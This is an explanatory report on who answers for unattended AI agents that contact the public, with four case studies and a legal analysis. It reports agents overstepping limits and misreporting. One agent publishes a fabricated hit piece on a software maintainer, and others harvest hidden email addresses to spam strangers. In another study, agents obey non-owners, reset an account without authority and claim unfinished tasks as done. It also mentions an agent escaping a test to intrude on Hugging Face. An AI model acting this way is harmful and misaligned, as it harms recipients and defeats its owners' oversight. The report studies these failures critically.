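# Accountability for unattended AI agents that contact the public at scale

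## Unattended agents and the parties behind a message

An unattended AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal with tools such as email and sends messages without a person approving each one. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software connected to the model lets the agent search the web, keep notes and send mail. Many of these agents now write to people who have never heard of them. Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that by September 2026 journalists, lawyers and academics were getting offers of odd jobs for a small fee from agents that members of the public had set up on a single service.

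When a person sends an unwelcome email, it is usually clear who should answer for it. An unattended agent's email may involve several companies and at least one person, and it's possible that none of them read it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described the investigator's task as working out which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. It judged the technical frameworks for doing this too new to assess.

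### What makes an agent unattended

Software has sent mail that nobody reads beforehand for decades. In a mail merge, a person writes a template and supplies a list, and the program fills in the names. A scripted bot follows rules that its programmer fixed in advance: send a welcome when someone signs up, send a reminder after three days of silence. Either way a person has settled who will get mail, what will be in it and when it will stop before the first message leaves. An unattended agent settles all of this while it runs. It may start from nothing more than an instruction to earn money. It then looks for likely people, writes to each of them afresh, reads the replies and decides whether to write again. ("Decides" is shorthand for a computation and implies nothing about a mind.)

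The person who started the agent may not know that a given recipient exists until the recipient complains. The agent's owner may then have to search its logs, if there are any, to find out how it got the address, whereas the owner of a mailing list can at least explain how an address got onto the list.

The word "agent" is applied to a wide range of software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products and required each to have four properties: it works with little oversight, breaks a broad goal into steps, changes things in the world through tools, and handles vague instructions and new tasks. Simpler automation, such as a mail merge, lacks nearly all of these properties.

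How much a person supervises an agent is separate from how capable the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and sorts it into five levels by what is left for the user to do. At the lowest level, the user directs the work step by step. At the fourth, the user steps in only when the agent gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off. At the fifth, the user can only read an activity log and press an off-switch. A fifth-level agent with an email account is unattended. So is a fourth-level agent, unless its settings require approval for every outgoing message. Even then, the user may barely check the messages. Someone clicking through two hundred drafts in an afternoon is not really reading them, and Feng and colleagues worry about users who rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes.

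An agent also counts as unattended if people watch it but don't approve its mail. This applies to the AI Village, a public experiment whose agents have their own email addresses. Its organisers mostly observe and occasionally intervene, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*.

### From a goal to an inbox

On 8 September 2026 the writer and developer Jonas Kgomo received an email from "Christopher", an AI agent that identified itself as one. He reproduces the email in *When the Senders Are Machines*. The agent had found Kgomo's publishing tool, Caveat, on the programmers' forum Hacker News. It argued that Caveat's real rival was a product called Ghost, not Substack, and offered to write a two-to-three-page memo on the subject within 72 hours, for a fee. It ended by assuring him that "no is a complete answer".

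Such an email begins with an operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it its goal and accounts. Christopher ran on iLands, an agent host. Agent hosts are companies that run agents for their users and supply the agents' email addresses or accounts. According to PawLogic's own announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), an agent there also gets a lasting identity, long-term memory and a balance of tokens, the units in which AI companies meter text. Thinking and writing use up tokens, and an agent with none left goes dormant. This partly explains why so many of these agents write to strangers asking for paid work.

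The host can call a language model belonging to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of having its own. The host's software sends the model a block of text containing the goal, the agent's notes and perhaps a page from Hacker News. The model returns either text or a request to use a tool, such as running a search or sending an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the block of text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a finished message.

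A sending service then puts the message onto the mail network. Some hosts may do this themselves, and others can pay another company to do it. Nylas sells mailboxes for agents and advertises that, to anyone who deals with them, they are "indistinguishable from a human-operated account". The mailbox provider, a company such as Google or Microsoft, receives and filters mail for its users. It checks authentication, which is technical proof that the message comes from the domain it names. It also checks the sender's reputation, a running estimate of whether people want mail from that domain or internet address. Then it delivers the message, files it as spam or refuses it. The last party is the recipient, who in this case had not asked for the message.

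When an agent posts publicly instead of sending emails, a platform such as X, Reddit, GitHub or Wikipedia both carries and displays the message.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The goal, the accounts and whatever activity log exists | The agent, if there is a working off-switch |
| Agent host | Every agent on its service, with each user's account and outgoing mail | One agent, all agents, or all mail to one recipient |
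| Model provider | Text entering and leaving the model, and the account that made the call | That account's access to the model |
| Sending service | Its customer, the addresses on both ends and the volume | A mailbox, a customer, or mail to unapproved addresses |
| Mailbox provider | Mail arriving for its own users, and their complaints | Delivery to its own users |
| Posting platform | An account's posts and messages on that site | The post or the account |
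| Recipient | The messages that arrive | Further mail from an address, by blocking it |

Some of these powers are hard to use in practice. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they studied, and found none in four. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once. Nylas recommends rules that restrict an agent to allowed recipients, and it lists new outside recipients among the cases to pass to a human. An agent that looks for customers among strangers writes almost entirely to such recipients, so following this advice would mean involving a human for nearly all of them.

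The chain of parties behind a message is often shorter. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) also describes an email from an agent called Kudzu that was apparently running on a laptop. Its creator had told it to earn money, but it had earned nothing and cost $147.17 in computing. Because there was no agent host, a company could stop that one agent at a recipient's request only by cutting off its access to a model or a mailbox. An agent can also use its operator's own inbox. AgentMail, another seller of agent mailboxes, points out that every message then looks like the operator's own, which makes it easier for a stranger to find someone responsible. This is harder with a team address shared by several people and agents, since nobody in particular is responsible for what is sent from it.

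The host, where there is one, is the best placed of these parties to link an agent's actions to an account, because it holds both the user's account and the agent's mail. The other parties each have only part of this information, a problem that *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the observability gap. Recipients and platforms see what an agent does but not the account behind it, while the model provider sees the account and the model calls but not what happened as a result. Neither side can match the actions to the account alone. If the operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, no outside provider has any logs to match.

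### Three parts of accountability

Regulators tend to place responsibility on whoever deployed the agent rather than on the maker of the model, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), while practitioners reply that deployers struggle to oversee every agent they run. Singapore's framework for AI agents, as the law firm CMS summarises it in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, holds that humans stay accountable and that organisations should divide responsibilities along the whole chain. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers until it is hard to assign to anyone.

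These arguments tend to conflate three things. The first is attribution, which means establishing which operator is behind a message. The second is getting that operator, or someone with power over the agent, to answer or to stop the agent. The third is remedy, which can be money, a correction, the deletion of personal data, or a penalty that makes a repeat less likely.

Christopher's email shows that stopping an agent is different from knowing who is responsible for it. If Kgomo had replied "no" and the agent had never written again, he still would not have known who had set it running or whether anyone had approved the approach. Kgomo himself says that he welcomed the AI label, but that it did not tell him who had authorised the contact or who could answer for what followed. If he had already paid for the memo and it had proved worthless, he would have needed a person or company to pursue,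 because he could not have pursued the agent itself.

A recipient can identify the company hosting an agent without getting a response from it or learning who operates the agent. Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, recounts in *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he got more than a dozen pitches in three days from agents with different names. All came from one domain, so he soon identified the host and its founder. He asked the founder for comment but had heard nothing when he published, and the operators of the individual agents were still anonymous.

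People can also stop an agent well before they know whose it is. Chocron and colleagues cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an agent that had escaped from an OpenAI test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in its own evaluation, but nobody connected the two events until the investigations met. On a smaller scale, a person can block a nuisance sender without knowing who it is. A remedy is harder to get because somebody identifiable has to provide it.

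### Fleets and the scaling questions

A fleet is a group of agents run by one operator or one agent host. Fleets are an ordinary product. Nylas, for example, markets deployments in which each agent has its own mailbox. Fleets change the problem because the number of messages a recipient gets can no longer be inferred from the number a sender sends.

If a thousand agents each email ten people a week, and one agent in twenty-five includes the same well-known professor, the professor receives forty emails that week even though no agent has sent more than ten. In general, if each of *N* agents contacts a given person with probability *p*, that person can expect *N* × *p* messages, however few each agent sends. Forty a week is also roughly what Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, told Koebler he had received from iLands agents. The founder said a review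 had found no platform directive and no human orchestration behind the messages. That is believable, because agents with similar models and goals, searching the same web, will plausibly settle on the same people without anyone telling them to.

If one operator runs all thousand agents in a fleet, tracing a single email leads to the person responsible for all of them. If the agents instead belong to different operators on an agent host, tracing all forty emails could lead to forty operators who each caused one, and each could fairly call that reasonable. Only the host can see the total. The professor cannot tell it from any one message, because a carefully tailored email looks the same whether it is the only one or one of ten thousand.

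Any mechanism for holding someone accountable therefore has to be judged on four questions of scale. The first is whether it counts a fleet of agents as one sender. A limit of fifty messages a day per address does not, because a fleet with a thousand addresses could still send fifty thousand messages a day.

The next question is whether the recipient's effort stays constant as agents multiply. If each agent must be told separately to stop, forty agents require forty refusals. In September 2026, iLands added an unsubscribe link that can cover all mail from the service, as Koebler confirmed, so one refusal is enough there. The link doesn't stop mail from agents on other hosts.

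A rule that relies on operators to identify themselves will mostly reach those willing to be found. Some operators hide on purpose, behind shell companies or decentralised networks. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the stranger case of an owner who dies while the agent keeps running.

Chocron and colleagues think existing methods of investigation are good enough for individual incidents but too slow for large numbers of them. Investigators can eventually identify the operator by combining platform records, payment trails and legal process, but every incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations. Chocron and colleagues compare this with the public catalogue of software flaws, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. The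 comparison is not direct evidence about agents, but the problem is, if anything, worse for email. A serious break-in can justify months of work by investigators, whereas an unwanted sales pitch takes up a minute or two of its recipient's time and will never justify its own inquiry.

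## Four cases of agents contacting strangers

Most unwanted messages from agents leave no public record, but those in four cases between December 2025 and September 2026 did. In each case, somebody published enough of the messages, logs or instructions to show how far a recipient could get in finding the person responsible. Whether the messages broke any law is a separate question.

### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

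Sage, an American non-profit, runs the AI Village. The experiment began in April 2025 with four agents, whose goal was to raise money for charity. By December it had ten agents, each with its own Google account.

On 22 December the organisers gave the agents a new goal for the week: to do random acts of kindness. They asked for as many acts as possible, for a variety of people, and would count an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. They also advised the agents to spread out and not all try the same thing. The instructions did not mention email.

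Several agents chose to email thank-you notes to people they had never dealt with. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own log, records 24 emails from Claude Haiku and 11 from Claude Opus on the first day. On the second day Haiku sent 31, Opus sent 12, and Claude Sonnet sent 14 to craft bloggers. The log then gives only running totals, with 118 "verified acts" by the end of 24 December and 157 by the end of 25 December. It is unclear whether these totals cover Haiku alone or all ten agents. They also can't be read as counts of strangers contacted, because the agents thanked one another too. The log gives the week's total as hundreds of emails, but a language model wrote this summary and it carries a warning about inaccuracies, so the figures are approximate.

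"Verified" meant that an agent had seen Gmail's confirmation and found the message in its Sent folder. The organisers had asked for confirmation that the recipient was pleased. By Christmas Day the agents had received one clearly warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

That day Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. Willison (2025) pieced together the sequence in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, using transcripts that the project's website loads in the background. GitHub, a site where many programmers share code, can hide a user's email address, but adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals it. The agent found Pike's address this way and sent the email six minutes later. It recorded the email as the third act of the day, after acts for the programming-language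 designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum.

Pike was furious and said so in public. Van Rossum replied only "Stop". Another developer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it.

It was easy to find out who was responsible. The email to Pike came from the domain agentvillage.org, linked to the project's website and included a notice that the sender was an AI system. Willison named Sage in a post the next day. The name on the email was "Claude Opus 4.5", however, and Willison saw comments from readers who were outraged at Anthropic, which makes Claude but had no part in running the experiment.

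On 26 December Sage told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and added the rule to their standing instructions. Within the hour it also barred them from commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub, which some had begun preparing to do instead. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, said that in retrospect this should have happened sooner. In November the project had reported that four of its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or invented details, though the agents had made up most of the addresses.

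Binksmith thought the Christmas emails had wasted little of anyone's time. Willison objected to letting software write to strangers without a person reviewing the message, whether or not it contained mistakes. He first thought Sage should have disabled the agents' email accounts. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open a webmail account elsewhere, so some of the protection has to come from an instruction that the agent may or may not follow.

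### MJ Rathbun's attack on a software maintainer

The second case began in February 2026, when an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Volunteers maintain the library, which has about 130 million downloads a month. One volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the proposal. Matplotlib's rules require a human who can show that they understand any new code, and Shambaugh had written up this task as practice for beginners.

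Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent looked through his past contributions, searched for personal information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post was about 1,100 words long and presented invented details as fact. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* dates the incident to 11 February. The agent later apologised, but left the post up and kept submitting code to other projects.

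The agent attacked only one person, but it did so publicly. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted it.

Nothing in the blog post helped identify the agent's owner. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines, so there was no agent host to ask. Shambaugh publicly appealed to the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. As proof of ownership, he asked them to send him a unique key and also post it from one of the agent's accounts. Meanwhile a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night,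 for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not help establish whose software it was.

The operator came forward six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. They posted their account on the agent's blog, which showed that they controlled it. They said they had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, as a "social experiment". They had also told it to keep a blog so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages from it. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

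The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared, and that afterwards they told the agent only to act more professionally. They had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. They also published the file that set its personality, which included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech. The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator didn't know when some of those lines were added.

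All of this comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without the operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator did one or the other, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. The speed and style of the writing favour the first explanation. But the operator could have messaged the agent throughout the 59 hours, and there are no logs beyond its public GitHub activity to show whether they did.

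The missing records probably cannot be recovered. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped posting on GitHub. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reported that the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the server. The deletion stopped the agent but also destroyed the best evidence for checking the operator's story. The operator never explained why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack. Their apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

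Shambaugh came across clues to where the operator lived and what sort of person they were, but he kept the clues to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The operator therefore faced no consequences under their own name, and Shambaugh got only the apology and the shutdown.

### An agent with its own mail server

The AI Village agents used Google's mail service and Rathbun worked through GitHub, so either company could have closed the accounts on its service. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces an email from an agent that had set up its own mail system.

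The agent signed itself "Tenner" and described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude. By its own account, the only one available, it had full control of a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75 and a limited budget for using the model. It had 24 hours to get the wallet to $10. It also had three rules: don't borrow its operator's identity, don't forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never claim to be human if someone sincerely asks.

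The email described the obstacles the agent had met in its first twenty hours and asked Schneier for nothing. No site had stopped the agent by checking its identity, because other barriers came first, such as puzzles designed to keep out bots, blocks on data centres' IP addresses and minimum ages for accounts. The agent had obtained a working email address without buying a domain or supplying a card or phone number. It reported sending seven messages, six of which the receiving servers had accepted. The email did not list the other recipients.

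The email did not name the operator. The rule against borrowing the operator's identity is sensible, since few people would want an experimental agent opening accounts in their name. But here it also meant that the agent could be open about being an AI while giving Schneier nobody to contact except the agent itself. The one possible lead was the server's IP address, which appeared in the email's links. The company renting out the server presumably knew who was paying for it, but Schneier would have needed that company's cooperation or a court order to find out.

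Schneier also published an email from a second agent, which had surveyed the sign-up forms on a network of discussion sites called Lemmy. It found that eight of the 257 sites asking for an application had put instructions in the form to catch bots. Most mail providers would not accept mail from this agent's own server, so it sent the message through another company's relay, which gave that company the power to stop the message. The agent gave the address of a website where Schneier could verify it, but the email did not say who ran the website or what the agent's instructions were.

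In his post, Schneier didn't try to trace either operator and didn't report that anything had changed. He guessed that the models' training data contained many examples of people writing to him about security problems.

### iLands and the cost of staying active

The agents on iLands were writing to people to earn tokens. An iLands token is worth about a tenth of a cent of computing and is different from the tokens AI companies use to meter text. Founder Kaixin Tang counted more than 27,000 agents on the platform in September 2026. Each had started with between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, and they were spending about 230 a day on average. At that rate, the smallest starting balance would last 13 days and the largest about six weeks. An agent that had earned nothing by then would go dormant.

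Tang's figures also suggest that the agents' situation was less desperate than their emails implied. Only 173 agents, well under 1%, were dormant, and they could be revived. The company was still paying much of the cost of running the others. But an agent called Yun told the news site Futurism that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me", and that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that Yun's profile picture looked like a child. Futurism had received more than a dozen such emails in the six weeks to 15 September.

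Rascal, a publication about tabletop games, covered one agent's work in more detail. On 11 September it got an email from "Valdris", which identified itself as an iLands agent. The email announced a five-page *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure priced at 2,500 tokens, or $2.50 at Tang's rate. In *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, Codega (2026) wrote that the adventure was garbage.

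Valdris kept a public diary on iLands, so Codega could see what it did next. On 12 September it read another games site's guidelines, learned that the site did not accept AI-generated work and sent it nothing. Three days later it was looking up contact details for three more outlets. On 16 September someone at Rascal wrote back to explain the publication's policy against AI, not realising that Valdris was an AI even though its original email had said so. Valdris then recorded the refusal in its diary.

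The diary belonged to an agent whose user went by "Maltrix". Codega thought this user had probably told Valdris to create something and sell it, but could not see the instruction. That username is the closest any of the press accounts comes to identifying an operator on iLands.

Nobody outside the company knows how many people the agents emailed. The 27,000 figure is the number of agents, including any that never contacted anyone. Recipients could count only the emails they received. Jeff Sebo, who estimated that he got about 40 in a week, told Koebler that he first noticed the emails on 9 September. Some arrived within half an hour of each other. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research on AI consciousness and welfare, and most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica also reported on the emails.

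The emails' domain led directly to PawLogic, which had named Tang as its founder in the launch announcement. Tedium concluded that Tang appeared to be a real person who had worked at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but Tangermann could not independently verify this.

Tang apologised to Sebo and promised to look at limits on how much agents could send, ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person, and controls for people who wanted no further contact. By 14 or 15 September the emails had an unsubscribe link. Tang also apologised to Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher who had complained of a manipulative email. The email had told Berg that whether a welfare researcher would pay an agent for honest work was an open question in his field. Tang replied that neither iLands nor any human had chosen the email's target or framing.

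That may well be true, but it doesn't clear the company of responsibility. PawLogic had given the agents email accounts and a running cost, and had encouraged them to earn enough to cover it. An agent on its platform could then end up asking Berg for money without the company having chosen him. Tang maintains that the company did not invent the scarcity, because computing has to be paid for, but the company did choose to let agents raise the money by writing to strangers.

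iLands was still operating on 12 October, when one of its agents published an article about the affair on a site for programmers. The agent, favour_ilands (2026), in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, pointed out that Tedium's piece gave different counts for different periods. It also found that nothing public tied "Leo Ashford", the name on one of the emails to Tedium, to a person or an account. The article ended by inviting readers to send in claims for the agent to check, at an iLands email address. The agent argued that this was different from emailing strangers, because readers had come to the site of their own accord.

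### Agents' own accounts of their owners

*Agents of Chaos* gives reasons to be wary of an agent's answer when a recipient asks who is behind it. In this study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 probing six agents and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, as Rathbun had. Each had an owner, its own email account and virtual machine, and access to a shared chat server. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

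The first exercise was a small version of contacting strangers, in which the agents got the names of people in the laboratory and had to find their addresses and send them a greeting. The researchers could then try whatever they liked, including impersonating an owner.

The study describes eleven cases that went wrong. It found that the agents repeatedly misrepresented what people intended, who had authority and who owned what. Some obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

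In one case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent owned by another researcher, Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash revealed that there was a secret, so Natalie asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and eventually proposed resetting the whole account. It twice asked Natalie for approval, although she had no authority over the account. It then reset the account. The reset left Ash without access to its email and did not reliably delete the secret.

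The study was designed to show that such failures can happen, and it does not estimate how often they do. The researchers also gave the agents wide powers and let many people talk to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. The agents seem to have been less independent than Rathbun, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. When one was told to check its email and respond where appropriate, it kept answering the same messages, and its owner needed several days to get the instruction right.

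Still, an agent that accepts the wrong person's approval may also give a stranger the wrong name for its owner. After the attack, Rathbun publicly gave conflicting accounts of who controlled it. It wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. Tenner's description of its three rules calls for the same caution, because only its operator can check it.

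### What led to someone responsible

Across the four cases, recipients quickly found someone responsible only when the message or its domain named an organisation.

| Case | What the message or its domain pointed to | Who came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | The project and its website | Sage, which ran all ten agents | About a day |
| MJ Rathbun | The agent's own name and accounts | An operator who remained anonymous | Six days |
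| Tenner | The agent's name and its server | Nobody | No operator found |
| iLands | The agent host | PawLogic and its founder, but no operator beyond a username | Host named in the emails |

An anonymous operator can come forward, as Rathbun's did, but the operator decides when to do so and how much to reveal. Tenner's operator could choose to say nothing. Both agents had disclosed that they were AI, but as with Christopher's email, the disclosure did not identify anyone.

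It also mattered which party the message named. The AI Village emails led recipients to the operator, Sage, which could change the instructions of all ten agents at once. The iLands emails led them to a host that could add an unsubscribe link for everyone but had not written each agent's instructions. A recipient would still have had to ask the company or find Maltrix to learn what Maltrix had told Valdris.

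Even when the organisation could be found, it did not necessarily act, and publicity seems to have made a difference. Futurism had been receiving iLands emails for about six weeks before the unsubscribe link appeared, only days after Smith's article and Sebo's first complaints. Sage did not ban unsolicited mail after the 300 AI Village emails in November. It did so the day after Rob Pike, who has a larger following than most people who get an email from an agent, received his. Binksmith said the reasons were Pike's reaction and a more negative response from others than the team had expected.

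## Who is legally responsible for what an agent sends

Software is not a legal person. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in *Agentic AI Part II* that an agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. If an agent's message misleads a customer or ruins a reputation, a court has to attribute the act to a human or a company. The firm expects judges to apply existing rules, such as agency law and product liability. Those rules were developed for employees, tools and faulty goods. An unattended agent resembles all three, and the comparison a court chooses will affect what the claimant has to prove.

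### Electronic agents and human agents

Contracts are the easiest case. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act, or respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. Every US state except New York has enacted a version. Under Section 14 of the Massachusetts version, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

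The drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They had in mind systems like an online bookseller's ordering system, but they also foresaw programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

If Jonas Kgomo had bought the memo that Christopher offered him, the operator could not have escaped the deal because nobody had read the offer before it was sent. Kgomo would still have had to establish who the operator was, because the act leaves attribution to other law. The act also applies only to transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. Most unwanted mail never leads to a transaction, so the act doesn't help a recipient who deletes the message, or someone whom an agent insults in public.

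Despite its name, the common law of agency does not readily fill this gap, because an AI agent does not fit the legal definition of an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition, one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, with the power to change the first person's legal position. Both must consent, but an AI agent is not a person and cannot consent to anything.

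Whether a court treats an AI agent as an employee or as a tool affects what the claimant must prove and how the operator can respond. An employer has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer was careful, but usually not for wrongs the employee commits on a venture of their own. If a court treated an agent like an employee, the claimant would not need to prove that the operator had been careless. The operator could argue, however, that the agent had acted outside its job, which in MJ Rathbun's case was to fix scientific software. If the court treated the agent as a tool, the operator could not make that argument, but the claimant would usually have to prove that the operator was at fault.

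Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as unclear authority and disloyalty. One of their solutions relies on websites limiting what an agent may do through the interfaces they provide for other software. This suits shopping and travel booking better than email, because anyone who has a person's email address can write to them.

Agency law applies between companies, which are legal persons. In 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites the ruling as an example of responsibility for automated conduct. The host of an AI agent could similarly be the legal agent of its users, depending on what they had authorised it to do.

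### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI came from a dispute over a few hundred dollars between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot gave the wrong rule for reduced bereavement fares, which was that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

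In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though it is often attributed to the airline.

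Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument. He found that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

But Moffatt had an unusually strong claim. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, Moffatt had relied on its answer, and the loss was easy to calculate from the fares. A professor who deletes forty emails from iLands agents has no such relationship with the senders and has not relied on anything they wrote. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

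### California's AB 316

California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, applies the bar to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which is broad enough to cover an operator, an agent host and a model provider.

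The law was a precaution. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it. It also stressed that claimants must still prove every part of their case, which in negligence means a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and a loss caused by that failure. One group supporting the bill conceded that the bill would not make any of this easier to prove.

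Two business groups feared that courts would read California's *AB 316* as banning all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to the Legislature's later analysis of the bill, senators then amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

An operator in California cannot argue "the agent did it, not me", but can argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent instructed to fix code to attack a volunteer. The two arguments are similar, so courts will probably need time to separate them. Evidence that others were at fault also matters, because each defendant in a California injury case pays only its own share of the damages for distress or lost reputation. If a jury assigned most of the fault to an operator whom nobody could find, that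 share of those damages would go unpaid.

### Negligence on the Rathbun facts

Suppose Scott Shambaugh had learned the name of MJ Rathbun's operator and sued for negligence in an American court. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property, and running an agent on a public website fits that description. But Shambaugh would have a problem from the start, because American courts are much more willing to impose a duty of care for physical injury than for distress or lost income alone.

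The next dispute would be over foreseeability. Blycha and colleagues argue that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its operator takes on, and published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions put operators on notice. The argument is persuasive when applied to someone starting an agent now, but it was less so in February 2026, when Shambaugh himself called the attack the first of its kind.

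The operator admitted leaving the agent to answer comments and publish posts without their review, which is good evidence of a lack of care. They had also told it to set its own reminders to check for mentions. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, and requiring approval for any post that named a person would have taken the operator a few minutes a week.

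The operator would have some defenses. The agent's personality file was mild. It included the rule "Don't be an asshole," and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent may also have added some of the combative lines itself. But the file required the agent to notify its user of any edits, so the operator knew, or could easily have known, that the instructions might change, which makes it hard to excuse never checking them.

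The operator's conduct afterwards is even harder to defend. Once the agent had reported the complaints, the operator no longer had to foresee the problem, yet left the agent running for six days. Shambaugh could probably prove carelessness but might recover nothing for it, because courts are generally unwilling to let plaintiffs use a negligence claim to get round the limits on defamation when the real injury is to reputation.

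### Defamation on the Rathbun facts

In an American defamation case, the claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else and was to some degree at fault in doing so. The claimant must usually also show that the statement caused harm.

A defamation claim over much of Rathbun's post would fail at the first step. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and notes its accusation of gatekeeping. The complaint is close to the truth, because matplotlib requires that a human understand the code. Gatekeeping, like insecurity, is a matter of opinion. The post also denied that the code had any faults. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports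 Shambaugh's position that the code was below standard and that he would have rejected it from anyone. A court could check the code's quality, but overrating the code does not in itself defame the reviewer. The details that the agent invented about Shambaugh would support a stronger claim if he could show that they damaged his reputation.

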